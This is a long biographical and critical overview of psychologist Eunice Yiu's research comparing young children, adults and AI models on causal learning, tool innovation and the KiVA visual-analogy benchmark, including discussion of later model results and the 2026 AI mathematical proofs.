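# Eunice Yiu: career and research comparing children with AI

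## Education, current post and research questions

Eunice Yiu is a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. She gives young children, adults and AI models versions of the same task and compares what they learn. The tasks include choosing a substitute for a missing tool and working out what switches on an unfamiliar machine. She finished a PhD at Berkeley in August 2025 and has worked there as a postdoctoral researcher since September 2025.

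Most of this work concerns what a learner can pick up from other people's text and pictures, and what it can find out only by acting on the world and seeing what happens. AI models can absorb a good part of the knowledge that people have put into text and pictures, so Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, propose using them to sort abilities into these two groups. If a model trained only on human text can write grammatical sentences, then text must be enough for learning grammar. A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence that the task requires contact with the world, because the model may also fail if it is too small or the question confused it.

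A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained first to predict text and then usually trained further, often using people's ratings of its answers. A large multimodal model takes images as well as text. In the first stage of training, neither kind of model acts on the world and observes the result. Later stages can come closer to this, for example when a model writes a program, runs it and receives a score.

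Causal learning means working out what produces what, so that one can act to bring about an effect. An intervention is an action that changes one thing to see or produce a change in another. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, use fire and smoke to distinguish causal knowledge from association. A system may predict that the word "smoke" tends to appear near the word "fire" without having learned that fire makes smoke. Interventions show the difference, because lighting a fire fills a room with smoke but pumping smoke into the room does not start a fire.

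In the account of causation that Yiu and her co-authors adopt, an ideal intervention isn't caused by anything in the system under study, acts directly on the thing it changes, and influences the effect only through that change. Ordinary deliberate actions often come close, which is why a child can learn about causes by playing with a machine. The intervention can also be purely hypothetical. Saying that the moon causes the tides means that the tides would change if somebody moved the moon, even though nobody can.

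### Why psychologists set tasks instead of asking

Conversation is a poor way to find out what a child knows. A four-year-old who gives the right answer may have understood the problem, repeated something a parent said, or reacted to a word in the question. Developmental psychologists therefore design tasks in which these explanations lead to different behaviour. They use objects and words that no child has met before, so that children cannot answer from memory, and they add control questions. In a false-belief task, for example, a child hears about a character who is wrong about where an object is, then says where the character will look. The psychologist can learn something from the answer only if the child also knows where the object really is.

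Much of the Berkeley work uses the blicket detector, a machine that the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. It lights up when someone places certain objects, called "blickets", on top. The word was meaningless, so no child could have learned about blickets beforehand.

An LLM may well have seen a psychology experiment before being tested on it, because the psychologists' papers are in its training text. Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Comparing Machines and Children*, when they adapted twelve classic experiments for LaMDA, an LLM from Google. In pilot runs, LaMDA's replies cited the published studies, so the researchers changed names, objects and colours, including renaming blickets "zerpdas". They ran every task ten times and had coders score the replies from 0 to 5, with an automatic 0 if the model failed the control question.

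LaMDA averaged 4.33 on tasks about social and moral understanding, 2.91 on perception, 2.86 on theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe) and 1.34 on causal reasoning. In one reply, it said a zerpda was a bright blue wig.

In a task about gears, LaMDA scored 3.42 when one gear pushed another, but 2.02 when the machine worked only if the two gears pushed each other, which is a less common arrangement. Children in the original experiment had followed the evidence and accepted the less common arrangement as readily as the other. Kosoy and colleagues concluded that LaMDA was drawing on the causal relationships that text most often describes.

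LaMDA suited the purpose in one respect, because Google had not trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Kosoy and colleagues point out that such feedback may remove the mistakes a developmental test is designed to detect, and that outsiders rarely know what the raters were told. This complicates comparisons between children and commercial chatbots.

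Putting the experiments into words also changed the test. The original researchers measured how long infants looked at a scene, whereas LaMDA was given a description of the scene and a question about its preference. This weakens the evidence for the suggestion that social understanding comes through language while causal understanding needs exploration. The evidence also comes from only one model, in a version that was already out of date in 2023.

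### From Cornell to Berkeley

Yiu studied psychology, biology and economics at Cornell University from 2016 to 2020. She wrote honours theses on how toddlers rotate objects in their minds and on how neurons behave in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. The publications listed on her research page include two related papers, one from 2022 on how children insert objects into openings during play and one from 2023 on how hippocampal neurons respond to changes in social context.

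She began her PhD at Berkeley in August 2020, with Gopnik as her adviser. By 2022 she had published a conference paper with Gopnik and Jasmine Collins on how people and computational models complete three-dimensional objects. She became known in discussions of AI for a 2023 paper on what children can do that language models could not yet.

Yiu groups her research under three headings. Abstraction and analogy covers how learners look beyond surface features, and includes KiVA, a 2025 test of visual analogies for children and multimodal models. Active exploration covers what drives children to experiment and how they discover causes by experimenting. Curriculum learning covers the order in which learners encounter things. In AI research, engineers normally choose that order, but Yiu, Annya Dahmani and Gopnik reported in 2025 that children design their own curriculum when faced with a hard task.

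After her doctorate, Yiu stayed with Gopnik as a postdoctoral fellow. In May 2026 she described herself as a postdoctoral scholar affiliated with the Department of Psychology and the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR), and a June 2026 conference paper also places her at Berkeley.

### Collaborators and funders

Gopnik co-authored nearly all the work from Berkeley, and much of its theory comes from research she began long before LLMs existed. She thinks children learn somewhat as scientists do, by building causal models and revising them against evidence. Eliza Kosoy, who worked both in Berkeley's psychology department and at Google, led the earlier research that tested children and AI systems with a virtual blicket detector, and the 2023 paper draws on those results. Mariel Goddu shared first authorship with Yiu on a 2025 study of how toddlers solve problems that depend on causal relations.

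The other main collaborators come from computer science. Kate Saenko, a computer-vision researcher, is the last author on the KiVA paper, a position that usually goes to a project's senior member. Shiry Ginosar of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago also worked on KiVA, then joined Yiu, Gopnik and Kelsey Allen, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, on the 2025 paper about empowerment. In it they try to connect the psychology of causal learning with reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions, so the work needed people from both fields.

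Meta and Google, which both build AI models, have made grants to Yiu's research through BAIR. The current Google project concerns how models learn to use tools. The LaMDA study shows little sign that company support softens the findings. Three of its five authors had Google affiliations, yet it reported very poor causal reasoning scores for Google's model. Public money from Canadian research bodies supported the experiment on exploration described next.

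### Projects in 2026

Yiu's most developed current project is a collaboration with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Yiu and Mandana Samiei of Mila contributed equally to its June 2026 paper, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. Earlier experiments had found that adults struggle to discover conjunctive rules, where an effect needs several causes together, although preschoolers infer them readily. The same adults had less trouble with disjunctive rules, where any one cause is enough. The adults in those experiments only watched evidence that somebody else had chosen, whereas Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults choose the evidence themselves.

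Their online machine had four objects, some of them "nexioms" that could switch it on. The 306 participants formed three equal groups. Active explorers chose which combinations to test and when to stop. Each passive observer watched one explorer's tests and results, so both had the same evidence. Passive proposers suggested their own tests but received the results of an explorer's tests instead.

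With a conjunctive rule, 69% of explorers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of observers and 12% of proposers. Explorers and observers saw the same evidence, so it cannot explain the gap between them. Choosing the tests seems to help, perhaps because people choose tests that address what they are wondering about, though explorers may also just have paid closer attention. The proposers' result is harder to interpret. Samiei and colleagues take it to show that planning a test is of little use without seeing its outcome, but the proposers did far worse than observers, who had planned nothing, and seeing the outcomes of someone else's tests could well have confused them.

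Six LLMs then explored the same kind of machine, each with 24 runs per rule. All of them did worse with conjunctive rules, some much worse. DeepSeek's reasoning model found both the objects and the rule in all 24 disjunctive runs but in only 8 conjunctive ones, while GPT-5 did so in all 24 disjunctive runs and 22 conjunctive ones. Under the conjunctive rule, 34 of 51 human explorers got everything right.

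Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally stayed below the top human participants, but they define this group as people with perfect accuracy, so no model could have been more accurate. Their figures show that GPT-5 was more accurate than the average adult. Its successful conjunctive runs took 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults and 8.5 for the six top performers.

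LaMDA scored around 1 out of 5 on blicket tasks in 2023. That result cannot be compared directly with GPT-5's, because LaMDA read a description of the evidence while GPT-5 chose its own tests. But the unqualified claim that LLMs cannot discover causes from new evidence no longer holds for small machines like this one. No children took part in the GPT-5 experiment, so how they would compare is unknown.

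In the Google project, Yiu and her collaborators fine-tune vision-language models, a type of multimodal model, through repeated rounds of feedback in a simulated environment. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrower task. They want to see how a model comes to use tools for their causal properties, and whether it learns this in a way that resembles how children do. This addresses Yiu's question more directly than testing a finished model, because the researchers can add experience of acting and watch what changes. However, the simulation contains only the physics that people put into it.

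Yiu also writes that she is increasingly studying the effects of AI systems already in use. She wants to know how the way people interact with AI affects what they learn, and how values get into these systems and change as people use them. A blicket detector is not much help with these questions, which require studying users, probably over long periods, and asking whether people are learning rather than whether AI is.

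Her project on AI and people's cognitive and behavioural health is part of ARIA, a research institute that Brown University (2025) announced in July 2025 with a $20 million grant from the US National Science Foundation and with Berkeley among the partners. ARIA aims to develop AI assistants that people could trust in mental and behavioural health care, and to work out which kinds should not exist. Its leader, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, says that such an assistant would need a deep causal understanding of the world and of how its own behaviour affects that world. Achieving this is much harder than finding two nexioms among four objects, and the need for it gives Yiu's older research on causal learning a practical use.

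On 27 January 2026 Yiu was a keynote speaker in Singapore at Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory (FAST), a workshop at AAAI, a large annual AI conference. The workshop's organisers start from the idea that the important behaviour of AI agents often comes from their interactions with one another, and they look to developmental psychology and other fields for theories that might apply. In June she and Ginosar helped organise Humans of Generative AI, a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR on the gap between laboratory evaluations and how people use generative AI.

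In between, in March, Yiu visited Princeton University as a Diverse Intelligences Fellow. A research hub under the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths hosted her. The hub has a two-year grant of $799,999, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Natural and Artificial Minds* page. Its plans include adapting the methods of experimental psychology to evaluate AI, according to the foundation's *TWCF launches three global diverse intelligences hubs*. Yiu had been doing similar work at Berkeley since her doctorate.

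## The 2023 argument that language models imitate but do not innovate

The paper that made Yiu known in AI appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and, with new results, in a psychology journal that October. In the journal version, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) object that the debate over LLMs' intelligence treats each model as an individual agent, as does the phrase "an AI". They prefer to treat each model as a cultural technology, a way of passing on what people already know, like writing, print, libraries or language.

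Cultural technologies organise information as well as storing it. An index or a library catalogue, for example, helps readers find what they need and write something new. LLMs do this by summarising and recombining text on request. Yiu and colleagues think that early printing probably contributed to the Protestant Reformation and that LLMs may change societies just as much, so they don't mean the label "cultural technology" to belittle the models.

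### From the training objective to a prediction

The argument depends on a distinction between truth-seeking and transmission. A truth-seeking process builds a picture of the world and revises it when new evidence contradicts it. Perception, scientific theorizing and children's everyday reasoning about causes all work this way. They all face the inverse problem of working back from data to whatever produced it. Vision, for example, has to recover a solid object from a flat pattern of light.

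Transmission faithfully passes a representation from one person to another, whether or not it is true. People need it to learn a language, for example, but it can work against truth-seeking. Psychologists have found that children and adults "overimitate," copying even those of another person's actions that do nothing to bring about the result. This preserves complicated skills, but someone who copies without knowing which steps matter can't adjust when circumstances change. But children often leave out failed attempts and mistakes, which suggests that they have some idea of what the other person was trying to do.

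Yiu and colleagues then argue that nothing in an LLM's training is designed for truth-seeking. If thousands of web pages repeat a mistake, a model that predicts the mistake scores better in the first stage of training, and nothing in that stage checks the statement against the world.

The probabilities a model gives its answers don't solve this. It might give heads a probability of 50% because a coin toss is random, or give an answer about an obscure town 50% because its training data contained too little about the town. The probability is the same in both cases, but more data would help only with the town. For a similar reason, Yiu and colleagues dislike the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements. The word implies that the model normally tells true representations from false ones, and they think it does not.

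From this they predict that LLMs will do well at imitation and worse at innovation. Their definition of imitation includes some novelty. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one, and a Wikipedia article may be one that none of its editors could have written alone. Both examples stay within what people already know. Innovation goes beyond that, for example by using a causal principle to do something that nobody has shown or described. An LLM should therefore know that a hammer drives in nails, but have more trouble finding an unlikely substitute when there is no hammer.

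A training objective alone does not determine what a model will be able to do, though. Text describes the world, so a model that has learned how things work will often predict text better than one that has learned only which words go together. For example, being able to calculate helps a model predict the last line of a long calculation. The prediction that language models imitate but do not innovate therefore needed testing, and Yiu and colleagues used two kinds of experiment, one with the blicket detector and one with tools.

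Yiu and her coauthors limited their claim to typical language and vision models. They thought that reinforcement learning systems, especially those that build a model of their surroundings, come closer to truth-seeking, as do some robots and systems designed for causal inference. They considered all of these still very limited in 2023. They suggested that training on people's ratings may instead be another way of transmitting culture, because the ratings come from people. They did not intend the experiments as a "gotcha" test of whether AI is intelligent.

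### Drawing a circle with a teapot

In one problem from the tool test's innovation task, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. The right answer is the teapot, which has nothing to do with geometry, because tracing its base makes a circle. Most people associate the ruler with a compass, but it is no use for drawing a circle, and the stove is irrelevant. In the imitation task, the researchers showed the same objects and asked which would "go best" with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler.

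The other problems had the same structure. In one that Yiu and colleagues describe in the preprint, the task is to hold a cup of hot coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and the choices are a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. The plant pot is the useful choice because it insulates the hand.

Forty-two children aged 3 to 7 and 30 adults took part. Yiu and Gopnik's conference paper, *Discovering New Functions in Everyday Tools by Children, Adults and LLM's*, reports 40 adults for what appears to be the same experiment. The researchers also tested five LLMs. Because the models sometimes changed their answers when the options were reordered, the researchers gave each model every problem six times, once for each possible order of the three objects. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to 0 so that each model gave its most probable answer.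 Choosing the useful object scored 1, and any other response scored 0. The table shows the average accuracy.

| | Goes best with (imitation) | Novel use (innovation) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% | −3.2 |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% | +10.8 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% | −7.4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% | −14.2 |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% | −11.7 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% | −29.1 |
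| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% | −51.0 |

The clearest support for the argument comes from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. It scored 8.9% on the innovation task, where choosing at random would have scored about 33%, so something made it less likely to choose the useful object. The likely explanation is word association, since "ruler" appears near "compass" far more often than "teapot" does. Unusable replies also scored 0 and may have lowered the figure, but probably not by much, because the model answered most of the imitation questions correctly.

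GPT-4 fits the argument less well. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, which measure how uncertain each average is, GPT-4 scored about four and a half combined standard errors below the adults but less than two below the children. By the usual rule of thumb, the gap with the adults is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap with the children could be. The calculation is rough partly because the children's standard error probably reflects differences between children, while GPT-4's can only reflect differences between problems and orderings.

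If the argument is right, models should also fall behind people mainly on innovation. GPT-4 was 5 points behind the children on imitation and 9 behind on innovation, and that 4-point difference is weak support for a theory. The other four models trailed the children by at least 13 points on imitation, where LLMs were expected to excel. They fell much further behind on innovation, so the predicted pattern did appear, but it was weakest in GPT-4, the best model.

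In the May preprint, written before they tested GPT-4, Yiu and colleagues said the models were much less capable than both adults and children at choosing a novel tool. In October they wrote that GPT-4 was still not as innovative as adults. It did better than the other models, but they couldn't tell whether this was because it had been trained on images or on people's ratings of its answers. The second possibility would complicate a study of what can be learned from text, because the GPT-3.5 models had also been trained on such ratings.

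Another difference is that the children watched animations of each problem, which may have shown them the shape of the teapot's base, while the models read a description. Yiu and colleagues say that children also succeed with text alone, in work that was then unfinished, but they give no scores. The preprint also tested the image generator DALL-E 2, which drew people using the normal tools reasonably well but failed to show the unusual ones in use. That failure may have more to do with how image generators compose a scene than with whether a model understands tools.

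It is also debatable whether the useful answers were innovations. Participants only had to recognise a good substitute among three objects, not come up with one. Yiu and colleagues describe tracing round the teapot as an action nobody has observed or described before, but drawing round a cup or a plate is a familiar technique that could easily have been in the training text. If it was, a model may have chosen the teapot by imitation, while one that chose the ruler failed to apply something it could have learned from text. To tell imitation from innovation, the researchers would have had to search the training data, which companies rarely publish.

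### Yiu's public statements

Yiu put the conclusion more strongly in public. In a December 2023 press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, she compared LLMs to "a new form of library or search engine" and said that AI can transmit what is already known but "is not an innovator". She added that the models could summarise conventional wisdom but could not change or improve on it as a young human can. These remarks leave out the exception for reinforcement learning and causal inference systems, as well as the "(Yet)" at the end of the paper's full title. They are also hard to reconcile with GPT-4 choosing the unconventional object three times out of four.

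The press release introduced two errors. It says all the participants read text descriptions, but the children in the main experiment watched animations. It also presents average accuracy as a share of people, turning an average of 85% into "85% of children". That average might mean that nearly every child got most of the problems right, or that most children got all of them right and a few got none.

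Yiu did not present the limits of LLMs as permanent. She told the Association for Psychological Science that taking inspiration from children's curiosity and active learning might help researchers design AI systems that are better able to explore the real world. Yiu lists a May 2026 appearance on the podcast of the AI Capabilities and Alignment Consensus Project. She takes no position on AI regulation or catastrophic risk in the 2023 paper or on her website.

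### From cultural to social technology

Gopnik took the argument further with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which they published in *Science* in March 2025, compares large models to markets, bureaucracies and elections as well as to print and libraries. A market price condenses a vast amount of detail about production into one number, so a buyer can act without knowing the detail. Most of that information is left out and cannot be recovered from the price. A large model condenses human writing in a similarly useful and incomplete way.

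Farrell and colleagues worry that large models could make culture more uniform, because the models should be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. They also expect conflict between the people who produce information and the companies that distribute it, as with earlier media. They think talk of superintelligent agents distracts from these problems. Yiu was not an author of the article, and these political conclusions don't follow from the 2023 experiments.

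Farrell and colleagues claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that "scaling", meaning more data and computing power for the same designs, won't change this. They allow that another kind of artificial system might one day seek the truth as people do. To show that the models depend on people, they point to those who wrote the training text, the workers who rate answers and the users who write the prompts. But people also learn most of what they know from others, and this doesn't stop them from being agents or discovering things. The claim about scaling also doesn't cover changes in how companies train models, which have mattered a great deal since 2023.

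The view still has defenders. Shalizi (2025) calls it "Gopnikism" and describes LLMs as more like a new form of information retrieval than like minds. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi repeated that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They credit Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik with the "cultural" part of the idea.

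Whether LLMs are agents is a separate question from whether they can innovate, although the 2023 paper treats the two together. A model could produce something new without having motives of its own. No test score could refute a claim about what category LLMs belong to, but evidence can show whether they innovate, and the strongest evidence so far comes from mathematics.

### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no fast method is likely to do it. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof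 introduces a completely new construction.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

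These results contradict the general statement that AI is not an innovator. Nobody had written down a proof of either conjecture, so the models can't have retrieved one. A defender could say that they stayed within existing knowledge by recombining known techniques, but most human mathematics also builds on known techniques. If a completely new construction still counts as imitation, it is hard to say what would count as innovation. For the Riemann hypothesis, one could also credit Alpöge with the innovation and treat Claude as a very good library, which is roughly the role the 2023 paper gives LLMs when it suggests that they can stimulate human discovery. That doesn't fit Alpöge's own account of the last stage, and it doesn't explain the new construction in the other proof.

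The new proofs do not refute the narrower claim that predicting human text and images is not enough for innovation. AI companies now also train their models by reinforcement on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. A proof checker accepts a step only if it is correct, regardless of how many people believe it or whether anyone has thought of it before. Training against such checks is much closer to truth-seeking than predicting text is, and the 2023 paper already made an exception for systems that learn this way. The new proofs are evidence against extending the paper's conclusion from the models of 2023 to models with this additional training.

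The two proofs don't confirm the narrower claim either, because neither shows how much of the model's success came from reinforcement learning, the checker or what it had learned from text. If defenders of the 2023 argument attribute every success to whatever was added to text prediction, and every failure to text prediction itself, no result could count against them. A fair test would give the same new problems to one model before and after reinforcement learning. If the version trained only on text solved them too, the narrower claim would be wrong.

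Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for models, because a computer can check a proof. But to find out whether a plant pot will keep a hand cool, somebody has to try it or already know enough about heat and clay. The 2023 scores are a poor guide to how today's models would do on such problems, especially as GPT-4 already scored 17 points higher than gpt-3.5-turbo. Yiu's current Google project on tool use in simulation comes closer to an adequate test of the argument.

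## Visual analogies that three-year-olds can solve

To choose the teapot over the ruler in the tool test, someone has to consider what an object can do rather than what it resembles or usually goes with. Psychologists had found preschoolers poor at similar choices. When shown a target picture, young children tended to pick another with a similar object or theme rather than one that showed the same relation between different objects. In *Transformations and transfer* (2020), Goddu, Lombrozo and Gopnik put this sort of choice into a task about cause and effect, and 168 children aged 3 and 4 did surprisingly well across four experiments. Goddu, Yiu and Gopnik continued this work with toddlers in a 2025 study.

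KiVA (Kid-inspired Visual Analogies) turns this kind of research into a test for AI models. To solve a visual analogy, someone works out a rule from one pair of images and applies it to a new object. In *KiVA*, Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2025) compare this to seeing a wool sweater shrink in the wash and deciding not to wash a wool coat.

AI researchers already had visual analogy tests, but most used abstract shapes. In ARC, for example, a model has to work out the hidden rule that changes coloured grids and apply it to another grid. Raven's Progressive Matrices, an older test for people, uses geometric patterns with a piece missing. Yiu and colleagues object that the rules in such tests are arbitrary and often combine several ideas, and that children under six cannot solve Raven's matrices. The shapes also don't look much like the images in a model's training data, so a model may score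 low partly because the pictures are unfamiliar. Most of these tests record only the final answer, which doesn't show where a model went wrong. KiVA uses household items and toys from existing collections of 3D objects, and tests each step separately.

### Five kinds of change and three questions

KiVA contains 1,400 transformations, and a harder version called KiVA-adults contains 2,900. Both cover the same five kinds of change.

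| Kind of change | KiVA | Added in KiVA-adults |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Turns red, green or blue | Turns yellow or grey |
| Size | Doubles or halves in both height and width | Stretches or shrinks in one direction only |
| Number | One or two objects appear or disappear | The number doubles, triples, halves or falls to a third |
| Rotation | Turns by 90 or 180 degrees | Turns by 45 or 135 degrees |
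| Reflection | Flips along one axis | Flips along both axes |

In a trial about size, the participant sees an object on the left and a larger copy of it on the right. The participant first says what changed, choosing from which way the object faces, how many there are, their size, or nothing. A participant who answers correctly then says how the size changed, choosing from smaller, bigger and no change. Finally, the participant sees three before-and-after pairs showing a different object and picks the pair with the same change. Someone who gets the first question wrong skips the second but still answers the last, so KiVA can detect an analogy that a participant sees but cannot describe.

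Every question also has a "doesn't apply" or "none of these" option. A participant who guessed among the remaining options would be right 25% of the time on the first question and 33% of the time on each of the others.

### Children against the models of 2024

Forty-two children aged 3 to 5 took part, with an average age just over four. Each answered ten randomly chosen trials, two for each kind of change, which gave 420 responses. The researchers also recruited 250 adults online, and between 3 and 13 of them answered each trial. Everyone first practised on an unrelated change, a dot added to a geometric shape, and the researchers excluded anyone who still got it wrong after three attempts.

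The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-o1 (December 2024 version) and two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. Only GPT-o1 was designed to reason at length before answering.

The models were fairly good at naming the kind of change, and GPT-o1, GPT-4V and MANTIS beat the children at recognising colour changes and rotations. They were generally worse at saying exactly how the object had changed, and worse still at finding the same change in a new object, where LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS did no better than chance. GPT-o1 did best of the four but scored below the children on number and reflection. Adults were nearly perfect throughout. The children did about equally well on all five kinds of change, though slightly worse on rotation.

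Part of the drop in the models' scores from the second question to the third may come from the scoring. A model reached the second question only after answering the first correctly, so the second score covers only trials the model had already partly understood, while the third covers every trial.

GPT-o1 made more mistakes on the kinds of change that took adults longer. Babies also notice changes in colour and size early, while number, rotation and reflection take people more effort. Yiu and colleagues find the similarity intriguing but do not conclude that models and children work in the same way.

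### Whether the models failed to see or to reason

A model could fail the last question because it misread the example or the three pairs it had to choose from. It could also read all four pairs correctly but fail to match them, which would be a failure of analogy itself. The researchers ran several checks that help separate these explanations.

In one test, Yiu and colleagues gave the models the correct description of the change before asking the last question. They did this for a tenth of the trials, and only for number, rotation and reflection. The models still did poorly, so misreading the example cannot fully explain their errors. The researchers conclude that a model can have the correct rule and still not apply it reliably to a new object.

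But the last question also requires the model to identify what changed in three more pairs of pictures. If a model read each pair correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would read all four correctly only 41% of the time. Its score could therefore fall sharply even if its reasoning were perfect.

The trials in which nothing changed also suggest that the models have trouble with visual perception. LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS reported a change in every one of them. GPT-o1 correctly said that nothing had changed, but struggled to find the unchanged pair when the wrong options included a reflected object or a different number of objects. These trials have hardly any rule to extend, so it is more likely that GPT-o1 didn't notice the reflection or the change in number.

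GPT-o1 did significantly better on colour, size and number when it received four separate images than when it received one large composite. Models can mix up the features of objects that share an image, and separating the objects reduces that risk. LLaVA-1.5 could take only one image at a time, so it had to use the harder composite format. Separate images did not help GPT-o1 with rotation or reflection, which suggests that it had some other difficulty with those.

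When the researchers repeated a trial with the options in a different order, the models changed their answers most often on the last question, especially for number, rotation and reflection. That looks like guessing, although some of the variation came from the temperature setting, which was 1 here and 0 in the tool test.

Changing the prompts did not raise the models' scores. The researchers asked the models to describe each change in computer code, to reconsider their answers, or to write themselves instructions first. They also tried showing the models two solved examples of each kind of change and using the simpler wording written for children.

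They then gave only the last of the three questions to another 200 adults, 20 children and GPT-o1, again for number, rotation and reflection. The adults were about as accurate as before but slower, and the children were less accurate. Talking through the change evidently helps children, so the first two questions partly account for their scores in the main experiment. Those questions helped GPT-o1 only on rotation. They made no difference to its score on number and lowered it on reflection. It may already have been working out what changed before it answered, without being prompted.

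A vision model trained without text also solved some of the analogies, and it too was better at colour and size than at number and space. The weakness therefore doesn't seem to come from putting pictures into words.

### What the children's scores can support

Two trials for each kind of change are too few to tell whether a particular child understands, for example, reflection. A child who guessed on the last question would get both right one time in nine. The group results are more reliable, with 84 responses for each kind of change, but given the average age, only some of the children provide evidence for the claim about three-year-olds. The 2020 preschool experiments independently support that claim.

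It is also unclear how closely the children's first two questions matched the models'. Yiu and colleagues describe all the questions as multiple choice, but the script for children uses open questions. The experimenter asks "What do you think the change is?" and then whether the child can say more. If the children answered without seeing options, their task was harder than the models' and someone had to interpret their answers.

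A more basic problem is that participants may be able to solve much of KiVA without inferring a rule, because the new object starts with the same number, size or orientation as the one in the example. If two toys become three in the example, a participant can look for the option that ends with three without working out that one was added. KiVA-adults rules this out by giving the new object a different starting number, size or orientation, so a participant who sees two become three might have to choose the option where four become five. The researchers tested ten children on this version, and none did better than chance. Adults remained nearly perfect, while GPT-o1 came close to them only on colour.

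The ten children may have failed for other reasons, since KiVA-adults also adds unfamiliar changes such as 45-degree rotations. But their results leave open whether young children were applying abstract rules in KiVA or comparing the final pictures. The models could have used this shortcut too, so their low scores on number and reflection look more like a problem with visual perception.

### The KiVA Challenge and later models

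Yiu and colleagues think their findings show the limits of training mainly on flat images and text. They suggest that reasoning about number, rotation and reflection probably requires a deeper understanding of the three-dimensional world. The KiVA Challenge, a competition held in October 2025, produced evidence against the stronger version of this idea. It was a guest track at a workshop of ICCV, a major computer-vision conference. Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues' *The Third Perception Test Challenge* lists Yiu and Ginosar among the workshop's authors.

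*A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge* (jsalvasoler, 2025) describes the second-placed entry, a small image network. The network converts each before-and-after pair into a list of numbers that represents the change, then chooses the option whose list is most similar to the example's. On the test set, it scored 100% on ordinary KiVA problems, 100% when one feature of the new object had a different starting value, and 95% when two did. Its overall score was 95.9%, and its remaining errors were mostly in counting.

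The network learned from flat images alone, so such images evidently contain enough information to solve KiVA. But it saw about 1.3 million training examples, nearly all generated with the benchmark's own code, whereas the children had one practice problem. Its success shows that a machine can learn these particular changes with extensive practice, while the original comparison tested whether a general-purpose model could manage without it.

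Yiu and colleagues had argued that models could not "cheat" on the analogies by relying on their training data, because the same object changes in different ways in different trials. The challenge entry shows that practice on similar problems can help a great deal even when the test problems are new. This matters for later models because they may have trained on KiVA, which is public.

In *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose models on 700 KiVA tasks, counting a task as solved only if the model answered all three questions correctly. Random guessing would solve about 3% of tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 76.0%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 35.1% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 30.7%. These scores can't be compared directly with the children's, because Yiu and colleagues scored each question separately, but they show that performance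 varies widely between models. Das and colleagues say they cannot rule out that KiVA was in some models' training data, so Gemini's lead may not be entirely due to better reasoning.

They also gave the models structured hints about the patterns in the pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 51.0%, GPT-4o's to 42.0% and Gemini's to 79.0%. The improvement need not mean that the models became better at applying a rule, because the newer score includes the two questions about describing the change, which hints should make easier. It therefore may not conflict with the earlier finding that supplying the correct rule barely helped.

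Google DeepMind's video model Veo 3 had the same strengths and weaknesses as GPT-o1. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on 50 KiVA problems for each of four kinds of change, and had it draw the missing picture instead of choosing one. It completed colour and size analogies correctly but scored below chance on reflection and rotation, which suggests a systematic error.

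Analogies with more complicated pictures were still difficult for the leading models of 2025. *VisAnalog* (2026) uses natural images and problems at four levels, called steps. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.4% at the first step and 30.7% at the fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 71.2% to 29.3%. People scored 100% and 90%, though the human figures are only a rough check.

None of these results covers the leading models of late 2026. The published gap between children and models on KiVA was measured on models available by December 2024.

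## How children experiment to find causes

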